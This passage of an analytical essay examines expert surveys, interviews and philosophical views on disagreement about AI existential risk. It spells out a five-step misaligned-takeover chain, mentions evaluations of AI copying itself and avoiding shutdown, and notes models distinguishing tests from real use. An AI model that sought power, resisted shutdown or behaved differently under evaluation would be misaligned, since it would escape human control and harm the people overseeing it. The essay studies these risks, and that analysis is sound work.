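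A preference about marginal resources doesn't by itself show which kind of takeover respondents think is more likely, because it also depends on how much work people are already doing and how much good a little more would do. Suppose a leader thinks that misaligned takeover has a 20% chance and human takeover a 5% chance. She thinks that adding a hundred people to the thousands already working on misalignment would reduce that risk by 0.1 percentage points, while adding a hundred to the very few working on human takeover would reduce that risk by 0.5 points. She should ask for more work on human takeover, although she considers it only a quarter as likely.

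Some respondents did reason this way. One said his answers mainly reflected which problems were most neglected. Another gave AI-enabled bioterrorism a lower priority because he expected national security agencies to deal with it. A third wanted more work on human takeover partly because politicians and the public would find it easier to understand.

The lean against misaligned takeover was also very small. If the answers had a standard deviation of about one point, a score of −0.14 from 59 people is barely distinguishable from zero. Leaders also split by when they expected AGI. Those who gave it an even chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. The two groups might still agree about what AGI would do once it arrived.

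A critic raised another problem with the question. Some respondents may have thought the total budget could grow, and so voted for more of nearly everything. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one problem means less for another, and the largest existing field is the obvious place to cut.

He objected mainly to the choice of respondents. He argued that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a certain outlook, and had given them memos by prominent members of the same circle that urged more work on human takeover. The organizers then polled the guests and presented the results as the views of leaders in AI safety. He guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. Another commenter listed groups outside that circle that say they care about existential risk, including academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI development.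 He worried less about the guest list than about averaging the answers of the few real thought leaders with those of everyone else at a large gathering.

One of the organizers accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who worry about it, but he doubted that the memos had much influence. Soon after the memo platform opened, the organizers began ranking memos by attendees' votes, and some of those they had recommended did less well than others. Disagreements about how to divide resources partly prompted the survey, so many respondents must have thought about the question before. He also believed that many had completed the survey before they read the memos or the full agenda, though he did not have the data to prove it.

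This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the memos produced the 73%. It is a weaker reply to the claim about who took part, because people in the same social circles can come to share a view over several years without reading any memos. The survey shows what one influential group wanted to fund in early 2026. To use it as evidence about a mechanism, we would need to know what probability each leader gave to the two kinds of takeover, but nobody asked them for those probabilities.

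Questions about acceptable risk have a similar weakness. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Over half the respondents said the risk of humans losing control of AI, potentially causing a catastrophe, was at or above the level they considered acceptable. People who tolerate a risk of one in a million and people who tolerate one in ten could both give this answer, as could someone who thinks the risk is exactly at the acceptable level. The answer also doesn't show how respondents think humans would lose control.

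### Interviews about automated AI research

Interviews can show what people mean by their answers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about what would happen if AI systems took over more of the work of developing AI. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

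Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most also accepted that AI systems could one day improve themselves recursively, with each system designing a better successor. The paper reports in one place that all but one acknowledged this possibility and in another that two clearly dismissed it. The researchers disagreed about whether recursive improvement would lead to explosive growth. In 16 of the interviews, they raised technical doubts, for instance that computing power could be a bottleneck, or that AI systems might run experiments well but still be poor at choosing which ideas to test.

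If these counts are right, at least 11 of the 25 interviewees considered automated AI research one of the gravest risks but doubted that it would produce explosive growth, so their worry must rest on something else. The most common reason for concern, raised in 18 interviews, was that faster progress would make other dangers worse. "It just speeds up other threat models," one interviewee said. Seventeen feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or regulate it. Six mentioned that whoever automated research first might gain a lasting lead.

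So most of these researchers agreed on something that makes catastrophe more likely through many mechanisms. If automated research raised the probability of every mechanism by the same factor, each one's share of the total risk would stay the same. But a sudden acceleration might raise some risks more than others. It could help a company seize power, or leave developers with no time to notice that a system had the wrong goals. The researchers did not agree on which of these risks it would raise more.

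The interviewers may also have prompted some of the agreement. They asked each researcher whether automated AI research would create risks or significantly amplify other ones, which may be why many talked about amplification. They also defined the technology broadly, as any AI systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to the development of the most advanced models, so one researcher might have pictured a very good coding assistant while another pictured a company with no human staff.

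Field and colleagues found that researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company employees said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong and that their managers encouraged them to discuss such scenarios. One doctoral student said that academics who raised them risked looking like crackpots. Each group can attribute the other's view to bias, since people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the companies, which need to impress investors, and academics work in a culture that rewards criticism. The interviews included too few people from each group to show which explanation is better. Measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research are more direct evidence.

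Field and colleagues do not claim to have found a consensus. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, many of whom they recruited because they had published or attended workshops on closely related topics, or because another participant recommended them. One person devised the categories for analysing the interviews, and an AI system sorted researchers' positions for the charts. The study is useful mainly for recording the reasons behind those positions, which tables of percentages rarely include.

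### A question that would test agreement on a mechanism

None of these studies asked a large group how likely one fully described mechanism is. AI Impacts came fairly close when it asked whether some advanced systems in 2043 would take actions to attain power, but that is a single step. To test agreement on misaligned takeover, a survey could describe each step and ask for its probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

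1. By 2045, at least one developer has AI systems that outperform the best human specialists at scientific research, hacking, military planning and persuasion, and that carry out plans over several months without supervision.
2. At least one such system, in use inside or outside the company that built it, has a lasting goal that its developers did not intend.
3. At least one system of this kind deliberately tries to gain control over people, money or weapons as a means to that goal, although nobody has told it to.
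4. By 2050, AI systems that have done this are so powerful that no government or other group of people can shut them down or overrule them, and humans never regain control.
5. The result is human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects.

The respondent's probability for the mechanism is the product of the five answers. Collecting only the product would be a mistake, as the following two imaginary experts show.

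| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Highly capable systems | 90% | 20% |
| 2. Unintended goals | 80% | 60% |
| 3. Attempts to gain control | 50% | 50% |
| 4. Permanent success | 10% | 60% |
| 5. Existential catastrophe | 100% | 100% |
| Whole mechanism | 3.6% | 3.6% |

The two experts give the takeover the same probability but disagree about nearly everything else. The first expects powerful AI systems with bad goals but also expects people to stop them. The second doubts that anyone will build such systems by 2045, but thinks humans would probably lose a fight against them. If highly capable systems arrived next year and nothing else changed, the first expert's estimate would rise only to 4% and the second's to 18%.

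The same respondents should also give a probability for an existential catastrophe from AI by any route, and divide it among takeover, misuse, concentration of power and anything else. That would show each mechanism's share as well as its absolute probability. The organizers should ask for the overall figure before anyone reads the five steps, because support theory predicts that a detailed description will raise people's estimates. They could measure this effect by giving a random half of the respondents a one-sentence description of takeover instead of the steps.

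The organizers would have to define agreement in advance. They might say that experts agree the mechanism is a serious danger if at least 80% of them give the whole chain a probability of 5% or more, and that they agree it is negligible if at least 80% give it less than 0.1%. Any other result would mean there was no consensus, whatever the average. Reporting each step separately would show where the experts disagree.

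Respondents should come from a list compiled without regard to their opinions about AI risk, and it should include security specialists and political scientists as well as AI researchers. They should be able to say that they don't know enough to judge a step. Field found that most of the experts in his survey knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, so it would also help to ask respondents to explain in a sentence why an AI system might seek power, and to report separately the answers of those who can.

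Finally, the survey should ask which argument or piece of evidence most influenced each answer. If 300 respondents gave similar probabilities for the third step and 250 of them named the same two papers, their agreement would add little evidence beyond what those papers provide.

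## What follows when experts disagree about a mechanism

A survey that asked experts about every step of misaligned takeover might well find no consensus, but that result could mean several things. Suppose five experts each estimate the probability that a certain mechanism will cause a catastrophe this century. For every row of this table, someone could truthfully report that the experts have no consensus that the mechanism will cause one.

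| Situation | Five experts' probabilities | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| They agree that the mechanism is unlikely | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Each of them is uncertain | 30%, 35%, 40%, 45%, 50% | 40% |
| They hold confident opposing views | 1%, 2%, 2%, 97%, 98% | 40% |

If the experts agree that the mechanism is unlikely, saying "there is no consensus" is misleading, because they have a consensus against it. A layperson should normally think it unlikely too. She may still want some protection, as people insure their houses against fire, but only if the possible loss is large enough to justify it.

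If each expert is uncertain, the layperson learns that nobody has enough evidence to settle the question. Asking more experts of the same kind would probably produce similar answers. She should be about as unsure as they are, distrust anyone who claims to know, and prefer plans she can change later.

If the experts confidently oppose each other, some of them have misjudged the evidence or lack evidence that the others have. None of them believes the 40% average. The reason for their disagreement is worth finding out, because learning which side is wrong could move the layperson's estimate close to 0% or 100%.

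### Conciliationism and the total evidence view

Philosophers have mostly asked what the disagreeing people themselves should do. Conciliationism is the view that when two equally reliable people find that they disagree, each should move substantially towards the other's opinion. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Both should become much less confident, even though one of them may have done the sum correctly.

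The philosopher Adam Elga defends a strong version, called the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006). Suppose you and a friend judge a series of close horse races, and you have no reason to think either of you is the better judge. If you could reasonably be 70% confident you were right whenever you disagreed, after many disagreements you could conclude you were the better judge without ever learning who had won a race. Elga considers this absurd, so he thinks you should give your friend's judgment the same weight as your own.

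In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Thomas Kelly argues instead for the total evidence view, on which a reasonable opinion depends on both the original evidence and what people concluded from it. In one of his cases, two people study the same evidence, which makes a hypothesis 20% likely. One correctly says 20%, and the other says 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly thinks it implausible that the person who got it right should move as far as the person who got it wrong. In another case, the evidence supports only 30%, but one person says 70% and the other 90%. If averaging their answers made 80% reasonable, two careless people could justify each other's mistakes.

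The two views differ less on what outsiders should believe. Kelly accepts that someone who knows only that one person says 20% and another, equally well-informed, says 80% can reasonably settle on 50%, because those opinions are all the evidence she has. So both views imply much the same response for a layperson who has heard only the experts' numbers and has no reason to trust one expert more than another.

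Laypeople are rarely in quite that position with AI risk, since they can read some of the arguments. On Kelly's view, a layperson who correctly spots a flaw in an expert's reasoning should give that flaw weight. But she may be unable to tell a real flaw from her own misunderstanding, which is why Hardwig argued for deferring to experts.

A layperson may also have reasons to trust some experts more than others. Elga says we should weigh people's opinions by how reliable we would have expected them to be in the circumstances, setting aside our own reasoning about the disputed question. If you know your friend can't think clearly in hot weather, you can discount what she says on a hot day. Similarly, a layperson can take into account that some experts copied each other, or that many people studied AI takeover because they already believed in it.

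Elga also discusses a restaurant bill for which you calculate $28 and your friend calculates $280. You can reasonably favour your own answer, because you would have expected beforehand to be right whenever your friend's answer seemed insane to you. But you lose this advantage if she finds your answer equally insane and each of you has been right in about half of your past disputes like this. People at opposite ends of the AI debate often find each other's estimates ridiculous, so an outsider learns little from one side's incredulity.

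Philosophers still disagree about disagreement. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, defends the conciliatory view against critics who have declared it dead.

### Five estimates and three averages

Someone who wants to give experts equal weight still has to decide how to combine their probability estimates. *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* (2009) argues that several of the most obvious ways to state the view in terms of probabilities don't work. The choice of method matters a great deal when estimates are far apart. If five experts put the probability of a mechanism at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the mean is about 17% and the median is 5%.

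The mean is 17.2% and the median is 5%. A third rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so the odds for the five estimates are about 0.001, 0.010, 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5. The fifth root of their product is about 0.046, which corresponds to a probability of 4.4%.

The next table shows what happens when one expert changes her mind.

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
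|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 17.2% | 5% | 4.4% |
| Lowest estimate falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | 17.2% | 5% | 1.8% |
| Highest estimate rises from 60% to 99% | 25.0% | 5% | 9.6% |

The mean makes sense if exactly one of the five experts understands the problem and we have no idea which one. There is then a one in five chance that the right answer is 60%, so the risk is at least 12% whatever the other four say. The median assumes that the experts in the middle are the most reliable, and that it doesn't matter how far the others are from them. The geometric mean of the odds treats each expert's odds as the right odds multiplied by some error, and assumes that an expert is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Very low estimates therefore pull it down sharply, as they do the geometric mean of probabilities.

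All three rules also assume that the experts are mostly judging the same evidence. Suppose two experts both start at 10%, and each then makes a separate discovery that raises her estimate to 50%. Each discovery multiplies the odds by nine. If the discoveries are independent, someone who knows about both should multiply the original odds by 81, which gives a probability of 90%. But all three rules would still give 50%.

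Averaging experts' answers for each step of a mechanism can also misrepresent their views of the whole. For example, one expert might give the first of two steps a 90% chance and the second, if the first happens, a 10% chance, while another expert gives them 10% and 90%. Both experts think the whole mechanism has a 9% chance. But an analyst who averages their answers for each step and then multiplies the averages gets 50% of 50%, or 25%, nearly three times what either expert believes.

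No rule for combining estimates is best for every group of experts. Depending on the rule, a journalist could accurately summarize the same five experts' answers as a 4% risk or a 17% risk. Printing all five answers would be more informative.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and asked them to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Of the 11 sceptics, nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant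 spent 31. Participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls.

Each participant gave a probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the human population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A catastrophe caused by misuse of AI could count, but a machine takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous could not. The question was therefore about a version of the general claim, not about misaligned takeover.

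| Median estimate | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The gap narrowed slightly, but much of the change had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap that remained, because each side could summarize the other's arguments well.

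The equal weight view seems to require the two groups to split the difference, but neither did. Doing so with their initial estimates would have put both at about 12.6% by the mean or 1.8% by the geometric mean of odds. Elga might not blame them, because he argues that people who disagree about a difficult question often disagree about many related ones too, so neither has to regard the other as equally reliable on the subject. That description fits these participants. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

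The median sceptic was almost certain that there would be no existential catastrophe by 2100, while the median concerned participant was uncertain and put the chance of one at 20%. Neither thought a catastrophe was likely, so a headline saying that experts are split over whether AI will wipe out humanity would misdescribe both groups.

### What they still disagreed about

Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The groups also gave similar forecasts for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and widespread misery caused by AI. The medians were 30% for sceptics and 40% for concerned participants.

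But they disagreed about how soon AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement about risk to four questions:

- how long it will take before AI far exceeds humans in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
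- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI system
- how well society will respond to the danger

These questions cover most of the steps in misaligned takeover, so the participants nearly agreed on general claims about AI but agreed far less about the mechanism. The sceptics put the long-run chance of a terrible outcome at 30%, but such an outcome could include a slow decline over several centuries. A layperson who heard only the 30% figure might wrongly think the sceptics had conceded the argument about takeover.

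The organizers hoped to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. The sceptics generally cared more about demonstrations of harmful power-seeking and about new lethal technologies, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research. Evidence that resolved one group's doubts could therefore fail to resolve the other's.

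The study included only 22 people, whom the organizers chose because they disagreed, so it shows how people at two ends of the debate reason but not how many researchers are at each end. Its failure to bring them together is also not very unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents and found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run studies together that showed when each side's theory held, whereas the participants in the AI project could only argue about events that had not happened yet.

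In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future. One reader suspected the concerned group of special pleading unless it also trusts long arguments about other subjects. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, whereas a sceptic can just point to the record. A third noted that the concerned group saw it the other way round, believing that survival would require many things to go right. Each side can therefore accuse the other of relying on a long chain of events, as with Carlsmith's premises and the survival stories.

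### Where arguments about AI part ways

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) looked for the sources of disagreement in a much larger group, the guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They released the paper in December 2025 and have since revised it to cover episodes up to March 2026.

They used large language models to do the following:

1. Extract each guest's arguments about AI and break them into premises. A premise could be about present facts, future events, causes, definitions or values.
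2. Fill in premises that the guest had left unstated but that the argument needed.
3. Pair every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different person, which produced 9,182 pairs.
4. Find where the two arguments in each pair conflict, and identify the root disagreements, from which the others follow.

Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. Truong and colleagues then compared how common each kind of premise was in the arguments with how often it was a root of disagreement.

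| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causes were the largest source of disagreement about existential risk, and they made up a larger share of the disagreement than of the premises. Forecasts were even more overrepresented. But the two overlap. The original version of the paper found that the forecasts almost always depended on unstated premises about causes and definitions, so people who predict different futures for AI usually also have different ideas about how it works.

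The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how AI will develop and whether its harms can be contained. LeCun expects highly capable AI to arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks good AI systems can limit the damage done by bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks AI systems will keep improving and modifying themselves, and that people would get no second chance after a catastrophe.

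Truong and colleagues also grouped the arguments by mechanism. They found 38 mechanisms on one side of the debate about existential risk and 32 on the other, which shows how little agreement there is within each side. The most common pessimistic mechanism, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for humans, appeared in 14 arguments from 12 speakers.

Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and these guests were not responding to each other. They may also have kept quiet about their values, though the models looked for unstated ones. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but deciding exactly where two arguments conflict is harder than extracting them. The finding about values is more convincing because the adversarial collaboration, in which people had weeks to question each other, also pointed to different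 expectations about AI.

If this is right, experts could in principle settle much of the dispute with evidence. Truong and colleagues suggest that disagreements about forecasts should narrow as events unfold, and that research and critical tests can narrow disagreements about causes. The best crux in the adversarial collaboration had a small effect, which suggests that progress will be slow.

### Whether division is a reason to dismiss the risk

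In subjects where experts have good methods for settling questions, it is reasonable to dismiss a danger until they agree on how it would happen. If half of all astronomers denied that an asteroid was heading for Earth, we should suspect a mistake, because they can all measure its orbit.

AI researchers have no comparable method for predicting a takeover, so we should expect them to disagree whether or not the danger is real. Their disagreement also doesn't justify treating the risk as negligible. In the example with estimates from 0.1% to 60%, doing so means siding with the most sceptical expert against the other four.

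One reader of the Institute's summary makes a stronger case for scepticism. He says that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so one that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably not an exception. He adds that the superforecasters had little to lose by changing their minds, whereas people who work on AI safety would like to think that their work may save the world. This is a good reason for a layperson to lower her estimate of a takeover by 2100, but not to dismiss AI risk as a whole, since many of the same sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high.

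In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the argument that expert disagreement justifies dismissing the risks. They say that experts in a mature technical field do not disagree this much about how a machine works. They guess that practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have called global nuclear war a serious risk. By contrast, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about superintelligence, while Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with them for the work behind modern AI, dismisses the danger.

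They add that a technology is usually safer when the science behind it is immature. Physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter, for example, could not have built a nuclear bomb. But AI companies "grow" their systems by training them, and can make them more powerful without understanding how they work, so disagreement among experts about AI is not reassuring.

This is a good reply to people who find expert disagreement reassuring. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also reports a lack of stable scientific consensus, which it attributes to how quickly the technology is changing. Yudkowsky and Soares are less fair when they say that scientists who dismiss the danger offer few counterarguments, since the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration offered many.

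Yudkowsky and Soares concede that expert disagreement does not establish their thesis that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. An example shows how little disagreement adds to the case for it. Suppose a layperson thinks the field is equally likely to be mature or immature, and expects experts to be deeply divided in 90% of immature fields and 10% of mature ones. She gives their book's mechanism a 30% chance of being right if the field is immature and 10% if it is mature, or 20% overall.

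When she learns that the experts are divided, her probability that the field is immature rises from 50% to 90%, which raises her probability for the mechanism from 20% to 28%. Even if she became certain that the field was immature, her probability for the mechanism would rise only to 30%. To get close to the certainty in the book's title, she would need another reason to think that an immature field will almost inevitably produce AI that kills everyone.

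The field's immaturity also makes confident predictions harder to justify. If AI research resembles alchemy, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, critics can fairly ask how anyone knows what it will produce. They could answer that nobody needed modern chemistry to predict that alchemists would fail to make an elixir of life, because very few mixtures could have worked. Similarly, people who don't understand AI would be unlikely to create a safe superintelligence if very few possible designs were safe. This answer is reasonable, but it assumes that a safe design is hard to hit on. Sceptics dispute that assumption, and the division among experts can't settle whether it is true.

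### Decisions that depend on a mechanism

A person who suspends judgment about whether a mechanism is real may still have to decide what to do about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of a doctor whose colleagues see no clear winner between surgery and medication. She can decline to say which is better, but if she spends days deciding, the patient has in effect gone without surgery. Governments and companies that wait for experts to agree about AI have likewise chosen to carry on as they are.

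Some decisions require only the general claim. A rule that makes AI companies report serious incidents would help regulators learn about attempted misuse, unexpected behaviour by AI systems and security failures, whichever turns out to matter most. Suppose the rule would reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by a hundredth of its present size. For someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, that is a reduction of one in 100,000, or 80,000 lives saved on average in a population of eight billion. For someone who puts it at 60%, it is 48 million lives. Both can support the rule if it is cheap, because both think it would reduce the risk. Agreeing on the size of the risk would not give them a reason to support a rule they thought would do nothing.

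One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity will die call for the same policies, because both are far too high. This is right about incident reporting, but a long ban on advanced AI might be justified at 25% and not at 1%.

Other decisions depend on which mechanism the risk comes from. For example, a training method might make AI systems much more likely to do what their users tell them. This would halve the risk of misaligned takeover but increase the risk of misuse by half, because the systems would also obey criminals. In this example, two experts agree that the total risk is 10%.

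| | Takeover now | Misuse now | Total now | Total with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 8% | 2% | 10% | 7% |
| Second expert | 2% | 8% | 10% | 13% |

The first expert should use the method and the second should reject it, even though they would give the same answer in a survey of overall risk. Averaging their estimates would not settle whether to use it, since the average is 5% for each mechanism and the total is 10% with or without the new method.

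Deciding whether to publish a model so that anyone can download and modify it has the same structure. Publication makes it harder for a few companies to control the technology, but easier for criminals to remove the model's safeguards. The choice of where to put more resources, which split AI safety leaders, also depends partly on mechanisms.

Incident reporting depends partly on mechanisms, since someone has to decide what counts as an incident. A regulator worried only about weapons might not ask companies to report that a system had tried to avoid being shut down. But the regulator can start with a broad list and revise it, whereas a company training a system has to choose a training method, and to choose well it needs to know how the method affects the system's behavior.

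## Expert opinion compared with direct evidence about a mechanism

A company that wants to know how a training method changes its system's behaviour can test the system instead of polling researchers. A layperson usually can't run such tests, but she can read about them and read the arguments that persuaded the experts. After that, it isn't obvious how much weight she should still give to the experts' opinion.

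### When an argument replaces an authority

In his 2007 blog post *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky argues that someone who fully understands an argument can learn little more from the status of the person making it. He imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives reasons, a listener should believe the geologist. If both then present equally good technical cases, and the references check out, the geologist has at best a minor advantage.

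Yudkowsky explains this with a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. Someone who knows only that it is night should think there is a 9% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should think the chance is 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler. In the same way, a true claim tends to have good arguments in its favour, and those arguments persuade experts. The experts' belief is a sign that good arguments exist, and a person who already has the arguments doesn't need the sign:

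P(claim is true | argument, experts' belief) = P(claim is true | argument).

Yudkowsky admitted that this is never exactly right, because an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence and may judge a step by an intuition that took thirty years to develop. One commenter objected that people rarely publish their full technical case, and often publish only a small fraction of what convinced them. Another observed that popular cranks do well in debates because their audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical details. Yudkowsky made an exception for global warming, where there are so many observations that a layperson will do worse by trying to check them all than by trying to choose a good authority.

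For an argument to replace the experts, then, a reader must be able to do four things:

- follow each step and recognize a weak one
- check the premises, or find someone who has
- tell whether important counterevidence is missing
- tell whether the experts also rely on evidence they have not published

Seeing an argument makes an expert's opinion of it redundant only to the extent that a layperson can judge the argument herself. Suppose she finds an argument about AI convincing, but half of the AI arguments that convince her are flawed. An expert accepts 90% of the sound arguments and 20% of the flawed ones. Her probability that this argument is sound should rise from 50% to 82% if he accepts it and fall to 11% if he rejects it. If she were so skilled that only 1% of the arguments that convinced her were flawed, his rejection would lower her probability only from 99% to about 93%.

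### When an authority replaces one's own reasoning

Some philosophers draw nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argues that when we recognize someone as an authority on a question, that person's belief should replace our own reasons about it rather than be weighed alongside them. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Arnon Keren argues similarly in "Trust and Belief" (2014) that trusting a speaker gives us a reason not to rely on our own weighing of the evidence.

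The main argument for pre-emption is that it makes laypeople more accurate. Suppose an expert answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a layperson answers 60% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the expert is right 86% of the time. A layperson who sometimes overrules the expert because her own reasons seem strong will usually be right less often.

But the same numbers also support an objection to pre-emption. She should be 93% confident in the expert's answer when she agrees with him and only 86% confident when she disagrees. Pre-emption would make her 90% confident in both cases, so she would ignore a little evidence. A defender can reply that her opinion adds nothing when her mistakes aren't independent of his judgment, and that they seldom are, because he has usually considered her reasons already and knows what is wrong with them.

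Jennifer Lackey raises a more serious problem in "Experts and Peer Disagreement" (2018). Someone who sets aside her own reasons and defers to an authority can't use those reasons to recognize that she should stop trusting him when he says something monstrous or absurd. Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are strong evidence that we still have to weigh.

Replacing one's own judgment with that of experts, known as pre-emption, is most plausible for questions like the date of an eclipse, where a layperson can identify the authorities and they agree. Neither condition holds for misaligned takeover, because Hinton and LeCun have equally distinguished records in AI and contradict each other. But she may not be able to judge the technical arguments without experts either. She can do better by finding the parts of the question that people have observed directly, and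 trusting those people about what they observed.

### The consensus on climate change

Climate science offers an example of expert agreement about a cause. "Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature" (2013), by John Cook and colleagues, examined nearly 12,000 abstracts of papers published between 1991 and 2011. About two-thirds took no position on whether humans were causing global warming. Of the rest, 97% attributed it to humans. When Cook and colleagues asked researchers to rate their own papers, the result was again 97%.

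Mark Lynas, Benjamin Houlton and Simon Perry repeated the exercise for later research in "Greater than 99% Consensus on Human Caused Climate Change in the Peer-Reviewed Scientific Literature" (2021). They randomly sampled 3,000 of the 88,125 climate papers published since 2012 and found four sceptical ones. Their figure of over 99% is a share of all papers, including those that take no position, so the rise from 97% doesn't show that many scientists changed their minds.

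Both studies measured agreement that human activity is causing global warming. If researchers had agreed only that the climate would change a great deal, their consensus would resemble the one about transformative AI. Several kinds of public evidence also support the human cause. Physicists have known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide absorbs heat. The lower atmosphere has warmed while the upper atmosphere has cooled, a pattern that greenhouse gases would produce but a brighter sun would not. A reader who understands this evidence can attribute the warming to greenhouse gases without relying on the 97% figure.

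Even so, the consensus on the cause doesn't settle how bad any specific harm will be. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, therefore rates claims one at a time. Its likelihood terms stand for ranges of probability, while its confidence terms reflect how good the evidence is and how much experts agree about it. The table gives examples from the summary of its 2021 report on the physical science.

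| Claim | IPCC's assessment |
|---|---|
| Humans have warmed the atmosphere, oceans and land | Unequivocal |
| Humans are the main cause of the retreat of glaciers since the 1990s | Very likely (at least 90%) |
| Humans are the main cause of heavier extreme rainfall since the 1950s | Likely (at least 66%) |
| The Atlantic's main system of currents will not collapse abruptly before 2100 | Medium confidence |
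| Tropical cyclones have become more or less frequent over the long term | Low confidence in any trend |

Citing the 97% figure as evidence that the Atlantic currents will collapse would be the same mistake as citing a general survey about AI as evidence for misaligned takeover. The IPCC's table makes this mistake harder to make because it lists the currents in their own row.

### Reports and consensus on AI

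The *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, is the closest thing to an IPCC report on AI. In its 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues judge that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working without supervision. They add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers may miss dangerous capabilities before release. They consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will stall, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research.

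That range is too wide to settle whether the first step of the takeover chain will happen soon, which is one reason experts disagree about loss of control. Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, writers or advisers, so it would be wrong to count its hundred contributors as all agreeing with it. The contributors include Hinton, as well as Narayanan and Kapoor, who think existential risk estimates have no sound basis.

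In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani separates three tasks: producing evidence, synthesizing it, and forming a consensus about it. He regards the *International AI Safety Report* as the best synthesis, but he knows of no established process for forming consensus, which he thinks AI policy also needs. He proposes that the NeurIPS conference take on this task because it attracts more AI researchers than any alternative and has a high reputation outside the field.

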